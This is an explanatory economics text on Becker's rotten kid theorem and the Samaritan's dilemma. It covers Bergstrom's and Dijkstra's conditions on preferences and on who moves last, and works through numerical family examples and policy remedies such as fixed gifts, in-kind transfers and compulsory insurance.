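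The two predictions differ because Becker's model counts only money and ignores the free time A gives up by working. In that model, A accepts the job even though he keeps just a third of the wage. If he valued his lost free time at 12, a gain of 10 would not be enough, and he would stay at home and let the others support him. Most work takes time and effort, so Buchanan's prediction is safer for judging whether people who receive help will work. Becker's suits decisions that involve only money, such as whether to pass a profitable tip to the donor.

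### Givers who care what the money buys

Becker made an exception for merit goods, such as a child's schooling. The theorem still holds if the recipient buys some of the good himself, because help tied to that good is then worth as much to him as cash. It fails if his parents pay for more schooling than he would ever buy. An act that costs him 5 and brings them 11 may then lead them to spend more on his schooling, which he values at less than its price, without making up for the cash he gave up.

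Earmarked gifts can cause trouble even while the recipient still pays for part of the good. If he cuts his own spending by 60 cents per earmarked dollar, as in Becker's earlier example, donors have to spend $2.50 to add one dollar's worth. Donors also give less when he spends more, so each side has a reason to leave the other to pay. Becker thought that the recipient could even end up with less of the good than if nobody had cared whether he had it. He cited a study of American higher education in which each dollar of public spending reduced private spending by at least 75 cents in 1966–67, and perhaps by more than a dollar in 1959–60.

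This is close to Buchanan's conclusion, and Becker's remedies involve conditions and monitoring that his main theorem doesn't need. Giver and recipient can agree to match each other's spending, but then the giver has to check that the recipient does so. Becker illustrated this difficulty with a newspaper cartoon in which one drunk asks another for a dollar to buy wine, and the other asks how he can be sure it won't be spent on food. Parents may use school grades to measure a child's effort, or hold back most of their money for a bequest so that the child has a reason to spend sensibly while they are alive.

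This exception matters more if such givers are common, and Pollak thinks they are common in families. Parents may be willing to pay for college but not for a Mercedes, and a wife may want her husband to go jogging when he would rather watch television. In the 1991 edition of his book, Becker conceded that his failure to combine altruism with this kind of concern was the most unsatisfactory part of his earlier discussion.

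## When does the rotten kid theorem fail?

Becker's proof assumes that recipients care only about money. In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom gave examples in which the theorem fails because recipients also care about how they and the rest of the family spend their time. The benefactor still gives to everyone and moves last, but a selfish recipient can gain by acting against the family's interest. Bergstrom also identified which preferences rule this out.

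### How a recipient makes his own welfare cheaper

Once everyone in a family has acted, there is a fixed amount of money to divide, and each division gives the members a different combination of payoffs. The utility possibility frontier is the set of combinations in which no member can get more unless another gets less. Each set of actions has its own frontier, and the benefactor picks the point she likes best on it. A recipient's choice of action therefore helps determine which frontier the benefactor faces.

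If only money matters, the benefactor can transfer payoffs between recipients one for one, so the payoff frontiers are parallel and extra income only shifts them outwards. The theorem can fail when recipients' actions also change the frontier's slope.

Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, describes a household of two people with $3 to spend, who can buy a shared good for $2. Without the good, each person's payoff equals the number of dollars they spend. With it, each remaining dollar is worth 2 to the first person and 4 to the second. Suppose the first person is a girl, the second is her brother, the good is a piano, and a parent divides the money to maximise the product of the children's payoffs. The parent then gives each child half of the money left to spend, whether or not they buy the piano.

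| | Money left to divide | Girl's payoff | Boy's payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No piano | $3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Piano | $1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The parent would rather not have the piano, but the boy buys it if the decision is his. Without a piano, the parent could have given the children payoffs of 1 and 2 by splitting the $3 unevenly. She chose not to, because each extra unit for the boy would have taken a full unit from the girl. With the piano, the girl loses only half a unit for each extra unit the boy receives, so the parent gives him a higher payoff.

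Something similar can happen in Becker's example of reading in bed. While the husband, who controls the money, is away, an electrician offers to disconnect his night light in a way he would never trace to his wife. Becker argued that even a selfish wife would refuse. Losing the light would make the husband worse off, much as a fall in family income would, and he would cut his gifts to her by more than the extra sleep was worth to her.

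Bergstrom found that for reasonable preferences the wife does better by accepting. In an invented example, the husband has $100 to divide and, like the parent with the piano, maximises the product of the two payoffs. The light makes each dollar he spends worth 1.5 to him instead of 1, perhaps because he spends it on books, while broken sleep makes each dollar she spends worth 0.9 to her instead of 1. He splits the money equally whether or not he has the light. The payoffs are 75 for him and 45 for her with the light, and 50 each without it, so she accepts.

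Becker's reasoning is correct for a different couple, one in which reading is worth a flat $30 to the husband and costs his wife a flat $10. They have a total of 120 to share with the light and 100 without it. Her payoff would fall from 60 to 50 if she let the electrician in.

Bergstrom's "lazy rotten kids" choose how hard to work before their parent hands out money. In an encyclopedia entry on the theorem, Bergstrom explains that if a child enjoys money more when he has free time to spend it in, he can draw a larger gift by taking too much free time. Dijkstra adds that a child can make it cheaper for his parent to raise his payoff by being poorer, since he then values each further dollar more. The son who worked 10 hours a week did this with his mother. The lazy children are in effect Buchanan's recipients in Becker's family, although Dijkstra notes that Bergstrom did not make the connection.

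### Bergstrom's condition

To rule out this kind of manipulation, each recipient's payoff must take the form

uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

As before, a stands for everyone's actions together, and xᵢ is the money that recipient i spends after the gifts. Bᵢ(a) is what he gains or loses directly from the actions, such as tiredness from his own work or sleep lost to someone else's reading, and it can differ between recipients. A(a) is the worth of a dollar. It can change with the family's actions, but it has no subscript i and does not depend on xᵢ, so a dollar must be worth the same to every recipient, rich or poor.

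Now add up the payoffs. If the benefactor has m(a) to divide, the total is

F(a) = A(a)m(a) + ΣBᵢ(a)

The total is the same however the benefactor divides the money, so the frontier is a straight line along which one recipient loses exactly what another gains. The family's actions can move this line in or out but not change its slope. As long as the benefactor wants every recipient to share in a gain, all the recipients want F(a) to be as large as possible. The same is true in Becker's proof, where A is 1 and each Bᵢ is 0, so the total is the family's income.

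Bergstrom called this property conditional transferable utility because, once the actions are given, the benefactor can move payoffs between recipients at a fixed rate. A suitable change of scale can straighten any single downward-sloping frontier, but the property is demanding because the same scale must straighten the frontier for every set of actions.

The piano household has no such scale, because the piano doubles the value of a dollar to the girl and quadruples it to the boy. The example of the son who worked 10 hours fails the condition for a similar reason. His payoff was the logarithm of his spending plus the logarithm of his free hours, which equals the logarithm of their product, so his free time multiplies the value of his own money but does not affect the value of his mother's.

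### Work that costs effort

The theorem can hold even when recipients find work tiring, as the lazy children do. Suppose a parent has 80 and her son earns 100e from effort e. His payoff is his spending minus 50e², so each further bit of effort is harder than the last. This fits Bergstrom's form, with A equal to 1 and B equal to −50e². The parent moves last and equalizes her own spending and her son's payoff, so each gets half of 80 + 100e − 50e².

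| Effort | He earns | Gift | He spends | Cost of his effort | His payoff | She spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 21.25 | 71.25 | 12.5 | 58.75 | 58.75 |
| 1 | 100 | 15 | 115 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| 1.2 | 120 | 16 | 136 | 72 | 64 | 64 |

The son picks e = 1, which is also the efficient effort, and both end up with 65. He does so even though working harder cuts his gift from 40 to 15. The parent sets the gift so that the two of them share the son's extra earnings and the cost of his effort equally. The son therefore keeps half of the net gain, so he does best by choosing the effort that makes the total gain largest.

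The result would be different if she ignored his effort and evened out their spending. He would then keep half of what he earned but bear the whole burden of earning it, so he would stop at e = 0.5. She would still have 65 to spend, but his payoff would be only 52.5.

This changes the result for the grown child in Becker's family of three who turned down a job paying 30 because he valued the lost free time at 12. If the benefactor treats that loss like a bill for 12, the family gains 18 from the job and he receives a third of that gain, so he accepts. Effort the recipient would rather avoid breaks the theorem only if it changes what a gift is worth to him or the benefactor fails to take the burden into account.

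### How far the condition can be loosened

Children may still behave well in a family that does not meet Bergstrom's condition. The condition is necessary only to guarantee good behavior for every benefactor who wants all recipients to share in a gain, and for every way the family's money might depend on its members' actions.

Gugl and Leroux (2015) explain why in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*. Suppose that two frontiers cross, and the benefactor's favourite point on the first is the crossing. The second frontier has a different slope there, so she can move along it to a point she prefers, giving more to one recipient and less to another. If the recipient who would get less chooses between the frontiers, he chooses the first, which leaves her worse off than the second would.

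Bergstrom thought the necessity claim also required money to be "important enough", meaning roughly that under some set of actions, money alone could give a recipient any payoff he might reach under other actions. Dijkstra shows that this requirement is redundant. Dijkstra also allows the benefactor to help in ways other than handing out money, and finds that she reaches her first best if and only if recipients cannot change what their payoffs cost her, though the cost may still vary with how much she gives. In this version, where actions and help can change by small amounts, any outcome short of her first best is also Pareto inefficient.

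Bergstrom assumes that a dollar has a fixed worth, which is hard to believe because most people would get less out of an extra dollar if they were richer. Gugl (2007), in *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, calls transferable utility a very strong requirement and looks for a weaker one. Gugl and Leroux's later paper lets each payoff be a curved version of Bergstrom's formula, such as its square root, so that extra dollars add less and less. The frontiers then bend but still do not cross.

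The theorem holds for these payoffs if the benefactor is willing to substitute between recipients: when raising one child's payoff takes more money, she raises the others' payoffs instead. A parent who adds up her children's payoffs, giving less weight to further gains for a child who is already doing well, meets this condition. But this weaker condition does not extend the theorem to the son whose free time multiplies the value of his money, because his frontiers cross.

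Cornes and Silva (1999), in *Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection*, seemed to have found a way around the condition. The children in their model pay towards something they all share, such as heating, and the parent then redistributes the money they have left. She considers only the total amount left, so no child gains by leaving the others to pay. If every child contributes and none wants to change the total spent on heating, spending slightly more or less would benefit nobody, so the spending is efficient whatever the children's preferences.

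The flaw is that children rarely want the same total, as Chiappori and Werning (2002) pointed out in *Comment on "Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection"*. In one of their examples, with invented numbers, two children have 120 between them, mostly held by the elder, and the parent splits equally whatever they do not spend on heating. The elder's payoff is the logarithm of her own spending plus the logarithm of the heating, and the younger gives the heating half as much weight. The elder wants to spend 60 on heating and the younger wants 40, so the elder pays for all 60 and the younger pays nothing. A parent who maximizes the sum of their payoffs would choose about 51.

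The result does hold if the children have identical preferences and the parent treats them alike. Dijkstra adds that it does not apply to a benefactor whose own payoff is also at stake.

### Moving house and hidden effort

Some family decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to move to another city or have a child. Bergstrom credits Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak with showing that the theorem can fail dramatically in such cases. They studied where two-career couples choose to live. The spouses bargain, and one with better prospects gets a larger share. Neither is a benefactor who sets everyone's spending regardless of who earned what.

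Suppose a husband and wife each earn 50 and split the 100 equally. In another city he would earn 100 and she would earn 20. Moving would raise their joint income by 20, but she expects her weaker position to leave her with only 45 of the 120, so she refuses. Both would gain if he could bind himself to give her 60. He can promise to do so, but after the move he would have less reason to keep his word. If he cared enough about her to share equally voluntarily, she would agree to move.

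Couples can settle many disagreements because the same issues come up repeatedly. Someone who does not do the dishes this week may have to cook alone next week. But a move to another city happens once, and it changes each partner's bargaining position in every later disagreement. The couple also cannot make the move in small steps, checking at each one whether the partner who earns more because of it shares the extra money.

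The theorem can fail when effort is hidden, even if payoffs have the form Bergstrom requires. The parent with 80 could compensate her son for his effort because she knew how hard he had worked. Suppose instead that she sees only his earnings and he convinces her that an effort of 1 would bring in 80 rather than 100. She would then expect him to choose an effort of 0.8 and earn 64, and she would give him 24. But he can earn 64 with an effort of only 0.64. His payoff is then about 67.5 and hers is 56, instead of 65 each.

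Biologists have described similar behaviour in animals. *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?* (Bergstrom and Bergstrom, 2000) recounts Richard Dawkins's suggestion that offspring can get more food by exaggerating their need, because they know their own condition and their parents can only guess at it. Amotz Zahavi proposed a form of blackmail in which the young animal screams until its parent feeds it. The noise is likely to attract predators, so a parent that doesn't feed it will probably lose it.

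The screaming works without deception because it tilts the frontier. A mouthful of food might make little difference to a quiet offspring, but it can decide whether a screaming one survives. Although the parent controls the food, as Becker's benefactor controls the money, the offspring can still make its own survival the outcome the parent can secure with the least food.

### How often is the condition plausible?

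In the 1989 paper, Bergstrom called the conditions restrictive but thought they still covered an interesting class of cases. He is less hopeful in the later encyclopedia entry, where he writes that the theorem fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism". Bergstrom and Bergstrom likewise expect ordinary dealings between parents and offspring to violate its assumptions.

The condition is most plausible when everything the recipients care about has a market price. Bergstrom points out that if those prices stay fixed and household members share none of the goods, economists can treat everything they buy as a single good, money. Choosing between two investments fits this description well, and some chores fit too. If a son hates mowing the lawn but can hire someone to do it for $20, his parent can see that compensating him for the chore takes no more than $20.

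The condition is harder to meet for sleep, health, company and the choice of where to live, because family members cannot buy these from one another at a going rate, and what they would pay often depends on how rich they are. The condition is also doubtful when the recipient is very poor. If his next dollar buys food, earning a little less can make that dollar worth much more to him, and a caring benefactor will then want to give much more help.

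## Why does it matter who moves last?

A benefactor who waits to see what a recipient needs gives him a reason to be needy. She could avoid this by giving before he acts, but Becker's theorem works only if she gives afterwards. Becker's early papers did not state the order of moves. Hirshleifer (1977), in *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism*, pointed out that the order matters, using *King Lear* as an example. Lear hands his kingdom to two of his daughters during his lifetime and expects them to look after him. They then take away his attendants and shut him out in a storm. To avoid this, Becker's head of family has to keep her money until the children have acted, which Hirshleifer called having the last word.

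### What the last word is worth

Suppose a son can borrow his mother's van up to seven days a week. Using it for x days earns him 12x − x² and costs her 8x in fuel and repairs. If she sets his allowance beforehand and will not change it, he takes the van for six days, which earns him the most. He gains 36 and she loses 48. If she decides on the allowance afterwards, and would spend more on both of them when the family is richer, he takes it for two days, gaining 20 while she loses 16.

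Dijkstra analyses this game in a general form. Let b₁(x) be the effect of the son's action on his own income, b₀(x) its effect on his mother's income, and y her gift. If the gift is already settled, he increases x until b₁′(x) = 0 and ignores what happens to her. If the gift comes later, he stops where

dy/dx + b₁′(x) = 0

At that point, Dijkstra shows, dy/dx equals b₀′(x), so the gift changes by as much as his action changes her income. His stopping rule becomes b₀′(x) + b₁′(x) = 0, which is also the rule for maximising family income. After two days with the van, a little more driving would earn him money at a rate of 8 a day but reduce his allowance at the same rate.

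Moving last also has a drawback. Chami and Fullenkamp (1997), in *The Market Value of Family Values*, infer from Hirshleifer's argument that a parent who gives first leaves the child little reason to respect her wishes. But they add that a parent who gives last may face the Samaritan's dilemma Buchanan described, because the child can spend too much in anticipation of her help.

### What the last word costs

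A mother has 80, and her son earns 100e if he works a fraction e of his time. His payoff is ln(his consumption) + ln(1 − e), and her utility is ln(her own consumption) plus his payoff. They have the same tastes as the mother with $800 a week and her son, but smaller numbers make the results easy to derive.

If she cannot give him anything, he consumes 100e. More effort raises the first part of his payoff at a rate of 1/e and lowers the second at a rate of 1/(1 − e). These rates are equal at e = 0.5, where his payoff is highest.

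If she fixes a gift of y beforehand, he consumes 100e + y. More effort now gains him 100/(100e + y) and still costs him 1/(1 − e). Setting these equal gives

e = 0.5 − y/200

He therefore works 0.325 of the time with a fixed gift of 35, and 0.4 with a fixed gift of 20.

If she gives after he has worked, she evens out their consumption because she values his as much as her own. Her gift is 40 − 50e, and each consumes 40 + 50e. His marginal gain from effort is now only 50/(40 + 50e), which equals 1/(1 − e) at e = 0.1. He earns 10, she gives him 35, and each consumes 45.

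We can find her first best by treating free time as something the son buys with lost wages. All his time is worth 100, so they have 180 to divide between her consumption, his consumption and his free time. Apart from a constant, her utility is the sum of the logarithms of these three amounts, so she would put 60 into each. The son would then be free for 0.6 of the time, work for 0.4, earn 40 and receive 20 from her.

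If she can fix the gift at 20, he chooses an effort of 0.4 himself, so she can get this outcome without controlling his working hours.

| Arrangement | Effort | Gift | He consumes | She consumes | His payoff | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift possible | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 80 | 3.22 | 7.60 |
| She gives after he has worked | 0.1 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 3.70 | 7.51 |
| 35, fixed beforehand | 0.325 | 35 | 67.5 | 45 | 3.82 | 7.63 |
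| 20, fixed beforehand (her first best) | 0.4 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 3.58 | 7.68 |

The income effect accounts for the fall in effort from 0.5 to 0.325, since a fixed gift of 35 is enough to cause it. The strategic effect accounts for the further fall to 0.1. At an effort of 0.1, with the gift held fixed, more work would raise his utility by 2.22 per unit of effort and lower it by 1.11 through lost free time. He does not do the extra work because the gift would shrink by 50 per unit of effort, which would cancel the remaining gain of 1.11.

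The son can't get the better outcome he has with a fixed transfer of 35 just by working more. If he worked 0.325 of the time and she then chose how much to give, she would see that he needed less and give him only 23.75. His payoff would be 3.64, below the 3.70 he gets by working 0.1 of the time.

*Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra 2002), an earlier draft of the same analysis, mentions in a note another arrangement, suggested by Pollak. The parent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that specifies both the child's action and her gift. Here she could offer 20 in return for an effort of 0.4, and nothing otherwise. The son would accept if he believed her, because 3.58 is more than the 3.22 he could get without help. The economist Donald Cox added that she can get her first best this way only if the child prefers it to refusing. Otherwise she has to offer better terms, and Cox calls the result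 exchange rather than altruism. But her threat to give nothing is still not credible, because a son who turned the offer down and worked 0.1 of the time would get 35.

### Saving too little

The same arithmetic applies to a son who spends too much when he is young. Suppose he starts with 100 and doesn't work. He saves a share e at no interest and spends the rest at once. His mother has 80, which she will not need until later. His payoff is the logarithm of his early spending plus the logarithm of his later spending. This differs from the previous payoff only by a constant, so every choice in the table stays the same.

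With no prospect of help, he would save 50. If his mother decides on her gift later, he saves 10, spends 90 early, and has 45 to spend late, 35 of it from her. If the 35 were fixed in advance, he would save 32.5 and spend 67.5 in each period. He spends 135 over his life whether the gift is decided later or fixed in advance, and he would rather spread it evenly. When she decides later, he spends twice as much early as late because every 10 he saves reduces her gift by 5.

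Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, found this problem when they extended Becker's model of the family from one period to two. In a single period nobody saves, so Becker's children could not leave themselves poor by the time their parent gave out money. In Bruce and Waldman's model, the child is still selfish and dependent, and the parent still moves last. The theorem fails because saving changes how much a later dollar is worth to the child, which violates Bergstrom's condition.

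Lindbeck and Weibull had reached a similar result two years earlier, describing the problem as a *fait accompli*. By the time the giver decides, the recipient has already spent his money, and she can respond only to whatever need remains. In their analysis the two people care about each other, and the recipient may still overspend. They also apply it to two units of one organisation, where the problem resembles what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint. A factory that expects the ministry to cover its losses has less reason to avoid them.

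Lindbeck and Weibull suggest that compulsory social security might reduce the waste. In the example, a law could require the son to save 40, leaving him 60 to spend early. Later, his mother would have 80 and he would have 40, so she would give him 20. She would get her first best without committing to anything, because he could no longer influence her by choosing how much to save. He would vote against the law, though, since his payoff would fall from 3.70 to 3.58.

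The mother may also have to decide how much to save, and then the outcome can depend on what each expects of the other. Suppose her 80 has to last her through both periods, she can give only in the second, and the two choose their savings at the same time. In one equilibrium, she spends 40 in each period, he spends 50 in each, and she gives him nothing. In another, he spends 72 early and saves 28, while she spends 36 and saves 44. She then gives him 8, which leaves each of them 36 to spend late. In both cases, neither can gain by saving a different amount, given what the other saves. *A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers* notes that Lindbeck and Weibull's analysis also highlights multiple equilibria.

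If the mother chooses her savings first, only the outcome without a gift remains. She spends 40 early, and her son can see that she will have too little left to be worth exploiting. Barczyk and Kredler (2020) explain that many applied studies of family transfers model the parent as moving first, partly because this order leads to a single outcome.

### Giving early

If the mother who has 80 for later can give her son some of it at the start, a small early gift does not change the outcome. Suppose she gives him 20. He still spends 90 early and saves the remaining 30. She has 60 left, more than he has, so she gives him another 15 and both end up with 45, as before. The gift of 20 would achieve her first best only if he believed that she would give him no more later.

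A gift of 27 has no effect either, since he saves all of it and her later gift falls to 8. With a gift of 28, he has 128 and does better by spending 64 in each period than by running down his savings to get a small gift later, so his saving jumps from 37 to 64. Barczyk and Kredler find a jump like this in the standard altruism model, at the point where the child stops counting on a later gift.

The early gift of 28 raises the mother's utility from 7.51 to 7.66, close to her first best of 7.68, and makes the son slightly better off too. It leaves her with too little money to want to help him again, so she doesn't need him to believe a promise not to. Rebelein (2002), in *Ricardian Equivalence Survives Strategic Behavior*, describes the same mechanism in Bruce and Waldman's model, where a large enough first gift rules out a second and the child stops overspending.

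A government can do the same by taxing the mother and giving the money to the son early. If the transfer is 27 or less, she cuts her later gift by the full amount and nobody's consumption changes. If it is larger, she stops giving and can no longer offset it. Becker's prediction that families undo government transfers can therefore fail in Bruce and Waldman's model. Rebelein attributes this failure to the parent no longer giving rather than to the child's manipulation.

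To show this, Rebelein looks at government debt, which moves the tax burden from parent to child. Suppose the government takes 10 less from the mother and 10 more from the son in later life. She now has 90 to spend, and the tax takes all 10 of his savings. She gives him 45 instead of 35, and each still consumes 45. The debt has changed nothing, since he overspends as much as before and the family is just as inefficient. Rebelein proves this for a broad class of preferences, whether parent and child choose their savings together or either chooses first, provided that the parent still gives.

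If the mother gives early, she loses her influence over what the son does next. Suppose that after he has saved, he unexpectedly gets a chance to take 5 in a way that costs her 11. If she has given nothing yet, he has 10 and she has 80. Taking the 5 would reduce their total from 90 to 84, and his share from 45 to 42, so he doesn't take it. If she gave him 28 early, he has 64 and she has 52. She was not going to give him more, so she has no gift to reduce. He takes the 5 and ends up with 69, leaving her with 41.

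This single selfish act cancels the whole gain from giving early, leaving her with utility of about 7.50, slightly less than the 7.51 she would have had by waiting. If she could have fixed the gift at 20 with nothing to follow, she would have been left with 7.56, and waiting would have been better only if the act cost her about 14 or more. Whether she should wait therefore depends on how much damage he could do later compared with how much he would overspend now.

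In this example, she can't solve the problem by giving part of the money early and keeping the rest to influence him. If she keeps enough that she will want to give him something later, he goes back to spending 90 early. The later gift is her only way to influence him, but he overspends to get it.

Moving last hurts a parent more when she cannot tell laziness from bad luck, because her child can then work less with little risk of losing her help. Chami and Fullenkamp expect the child to work harder if she commits to a rule in advance, for example through a trust fund.

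### Dijkstra's two conditions

A benefactor does better by giving first in the working and saving examples, and by giving last in the van example. Dijkstra worked out what distinguishes these cases for one benefactor and any number n of selfish recipients. Recipient i chooses an action xᵢ, and the benefactor chooses how much help yᵢ to give him. The help can be money, time or anything else that raises his payoff Uᵢ. The recipients act simultaneously, either all before her or all after her. Her own payoff is U₀, and her utility can be any function that rises with everyone's payoff.

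Both conditions depend on the price of a recipient's payoff, meaning how much of her own payoff the benefactor gives up to raise his by one unit:

Pⱼ = −(∂U₀/∂yⱼ) / (∂Uⱼ/∂yⱼ)

If she gives first, she can reach her first best, whatever her altruistic preferences, if and only if every recipient's action satisfies

∂U₀/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ Pⱼ (∂Uⱼ/∂xᵢ) = 0

where the sum runs over all the recipients except i. The left side adds up the effect of a small change in i's action on everyone else, with the other recipients' gains and losses valued at what it would cost her to supply them. A recipient who already has his gift looks only at his own payoff, so his choice suits her only if the effects on other people cancel out.

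The condition has to hold only for small changes at the efficient outcomes. Dijkstra's stricter 2002 draft required that each recipient's action have no marginal effect on anyone else. In the published version, a son may do something that annoys his sister as long as it benefits his mother enough to make up for it.

If the benefactor gives last, what matters is whether the recipients can change the prices. Dijkstra's condition is that the payoffs can be written as

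Uᵢ = Gᵢ(x) + zᵢ(yᵢ, x)

U₀ = G₀(x) − F(z₁, …, zₙ)

with

Σₗ (∂²F/∂zⱼ∂zₗ) (∂Gₗ/∂xᵢ) = 0 for every i and j

Here x stands for all the recipients' actions together. Gᵢ is the part of a recipient's payoff that comes directly from x, zᵢ is the part that rises with the benefactor's help, and F is what the help costs her. Both zᵢ and F must increase with their arguments, except that zᵢ may rise or fall with x. The price Pⱼ is the rate at which F rises with zⱼ. If an action lowers some recipient's G by one unit, the benefactor must raise his z by one unit to leave him as well off as before. The last equation requires that these adjustments leave every price unchanged.

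In the simplest case, F is the sum of the z's, so every price is always 1. The van is an example, because both of them care only about money.

Equivalently, the condition requires the same set of actions to be best at every efficient outcome, however the benefactor divides the gains. Two days with the van is best for the family whether the mother is generous or mean. The condition fails for the son who values free time, because how much he should work depends on how much she gives him. The efficient effort is 0.4 if he gets 20 and 0.325 if he gets 35. He can also lower the price by earning less.

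Dijkstra looks for conditions that work for every altruistic benefactor, whereas Gugl and Leroux restrict the benefactor's preferences. Dijkstra's results cover only a single round of play in which everyone has all the relevant information and the benefactor never reaches the limits on what she can give.

Both conditions can hold at once. Take the son from the previous section whose payoff was his spending minus 50e², and whose mother also had 80. His effort affects only him, and its cost does not depend on how rich he is. He chooses an effort of 1 whether she fixes a gift of 15 in advance or decides on it afterwards, and both of them end up with 65, so the order of moves makes no difference in such a family. Dijkstra therefore distinguishes a positive version of each result, in which one order gives the first best, from a comprehensive version, in which that order gives the first best and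 the other does not, and Buchanan and Becker disagree only in the comprehensive versions.

Both orders can also fail to get the son to work as much as his mother would choose. Suppose the son who values free time works in her shop, and she receives half of the 100e he brings in. If she gives first, he ignores her half when deciding how much to work. The best gift she can commit to is 30, and he works 0.2 of the time. If she gives last, he works 0.1 of the time, as before, because she evens out whatever the two of them have. Both are below the 0.4 she would choose, but her utility is 7.56 if she gives first and 7.51 if she gives last, so she should still give first.

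Faria and Silva (2017) find that a parent can get her first-best outcome by moving first, even when her children have different preferences. Their model covers families in which parents and children care about shared goods. The result requires that the children depend on the parent financially and agree on how to trade one shared good against another.

Dijkstra applies the same reasoning to governments, with a welfare-maximising government as the altruist and private citizens as selfish recipients. If a citizen's choice affects mainly himself, as saving for old age does, the government does best by committing to a policy in advance. If his choice harms others and everything at stake can be measured in money, the government can do better by waiting to see what he does before setting its payments.

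| Type of action | Example | Benefactor gives first | Benefactor gives last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects only the recipient, and changes what a gift is worth to him | Working or saving less, with logarithmic payoffs | First best | Too little work or saving |
| Affects others, and everyone cares only about money | Borrowing the van | He ignores the cost to others | First best |
| Affects only the recipient, at a cost that does not depend on how rich he is | Work that costs him 50e² | First best | First best |
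| Affects others, and changes what a gift is worth to the recipient | Working in the mother's shop | Too little work | Too little work |

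## How can a benefactor help without inviting dependence?

### Fixing the amount

The mother with 80 gets her first best from a fixed gift of 20 only if her son believes she won't add to it later. One way to convince him is to hand control of her money to someone or something she can't overrule, such as a trustee, a statute or a computer program.

A gift that she can't revise stops protecting him against bad luck. Suppose he is too ill to work in some years. In those years, the fixed gift leaves him with 20 and her with 60. If she could still decide, she would give him 40 and keep 40. Her utility in a year of illness is 7.09 with the fixed gift and 7.38 with discretion. In a healthy year, it is 7.68 with the fixed gift and 7.51 with discretion. She is therefore better off keeping her discretion if the chance of illness is above about 37 per cent.

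She can avoid this choice if a doctor can confirm that he is ill. She fixes two amounts in advance, 20 for a healthy year and 40 for a year of illness, so he still has a reason to work when he can. Much of the difficulty with the other remedies comes from having no such doctor.

### Giving things instead of money

A benefactor can also keep her discretion and change the form of her help. *Transfers in Kind* (Bruce and Waldman, 1991) models a government that helps a recipient twice. If the first gift is cash, he uses it wastefully because he knows more help will follow. Everyone can gain if the first gift is instead tied to a use, such as an investment he can't turn into cash.

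A benefactor can help by paying for an investment directly instead of giving cash. Suppose a mother has 100 and her son will earn 20 next year, or 50 if he first takes a course that costs 20. Next year she will split their combined money equally. Without the course, each will have 60. If he pays for the course, each will have 75, so he would give up 20 now for 15 later. He therefore doesn't take it, even though it would raise his earnings by more than it costs. If she gives him 20 in cash for the course, he spends it on something else, and each has 50 next year. If she pays the college directly, each has 65, and both are better off than if she had given nothing early, though he would have preferred the cash.

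A benefactor who pays for a recipient's course has to know that the course is worth taking, and the recipient must not be able to sell his place. If he learns of a better use for the money, he can't move it there.

Giving insurance is a special case of tied help. *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate 1995) considers rich altruists and poor people who dislike risk and may suffer a loss. The government makes transfers to the poor on behalf of the rich. If it gives cash, the poor may go without insurance and rely on private charity after a loss. Refusing further government help wouldn't prevent this, because the altruists would still give privately.

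In an invented example, a man has 40 and a one-in-five chance of losing 35. Full insurance at a fair price would cost him 7 and leave him with 33 for certain. If he goes uninsured and suffers the loss, donors will raise him from 5 to 20. His payoff is the logarithm of what he has, so we can convert any gamble into the certain sum he would find equally good.

| Help in advance | Does he buy insurance? | He has, without a loss | He has, after a loss | Equivalent certain sum | Donors' expected cost |
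|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 40 | 20 | 34.8 | 3 |
| 3 in cash | No | 43 | 20 | 36.9 | 5.4 |
| Insurance worth 3 | Yes, he buys the rest | 36 | 36 | 36 | 3 |

Without help in advance, the recipient goes uninsured and relies on charity, because that is worth more to him than the certain 33 he would have with full insurance. If donors give him cash in advance, he still doesn't insure, so they pay again if he has a loss. If they give him insurance worth 3 instead, it pays 15 after a loss, as much as charity would have given him. Buying more cover then no longer reduces the charity he would get, so he spends 4 of his own money to insure the rest. Donors spend no more on average than they would have spent on charity, and he is better off.

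Governments provide a great deal of help in kind, but the Samaritan's dilemma may not be the reason. Currie and Gahvari (2007) judge in their survey, *Transfers in Cash and In Kind*, that the leading explanations are paternalism and taxpayers' concern about what recipients consume. A column on the policy website VoxEU describes conditional cash transfers, which usually require parents to send their children to school or to a clinic, as a possible response to the dilemma. But it rejects the dilemma as a general explanation for help in kind, because such programmes are still exceptional in rich countries. A benefactor could still gain from tied help in the way the argument describes, even if she chooses it for other reasons.

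### Making people save or insure

A government can also require people to save or insure, as Lindbeck and Weibull suggested. *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Lagerlöf, 2002) lists their article among five works from the 1980s that use the dilemma to explain or justify compulsory social insurance.

In the insurance example, a law could require the man to buy full cover for 7. He would then have 33 for certain instead of a gamble worth 34.8 to him, and donors would save the 3 they expected to spend on charity. The law would remove the waste but leave him 1.8 worse off. If donors paid between 1.8 and 3 of his premium, both he and they would gain. Whether compulsory insurance is fair to the poor therefore depends largely on who pays for it.

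Compulsory saving also affects people who never meant to rely on anyone. A woman with no rich relatives may have good reasons to spend her money at 25, on tools or on a sick child, and a law that makes her save it harms her without preventing any dependence. A duty to save doesn't help someone who has nothing to put aside, either.

### Paying for effort

The mother's usual gift shrinks as her son earns more. She could reverse this by adding 30 cents to every dollar he earns. The son who values his free time then works half the time, earns 50 and receives 15, which leaves each of them with 65. Her utility is 7.66, close to her first best of 7.68. His payoff is 3.48, compared with 3.70 when she chooses the gift after he has earned his income.

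Once he has done the work, she is happy to pay him 15, because that gift makes their spending equal. If he works only a tenth of the time, she will find it hard to stick to the match, because it gives him 3 and she wants to give him 35. If he is ill and earns nothing, the match gives him nothing.

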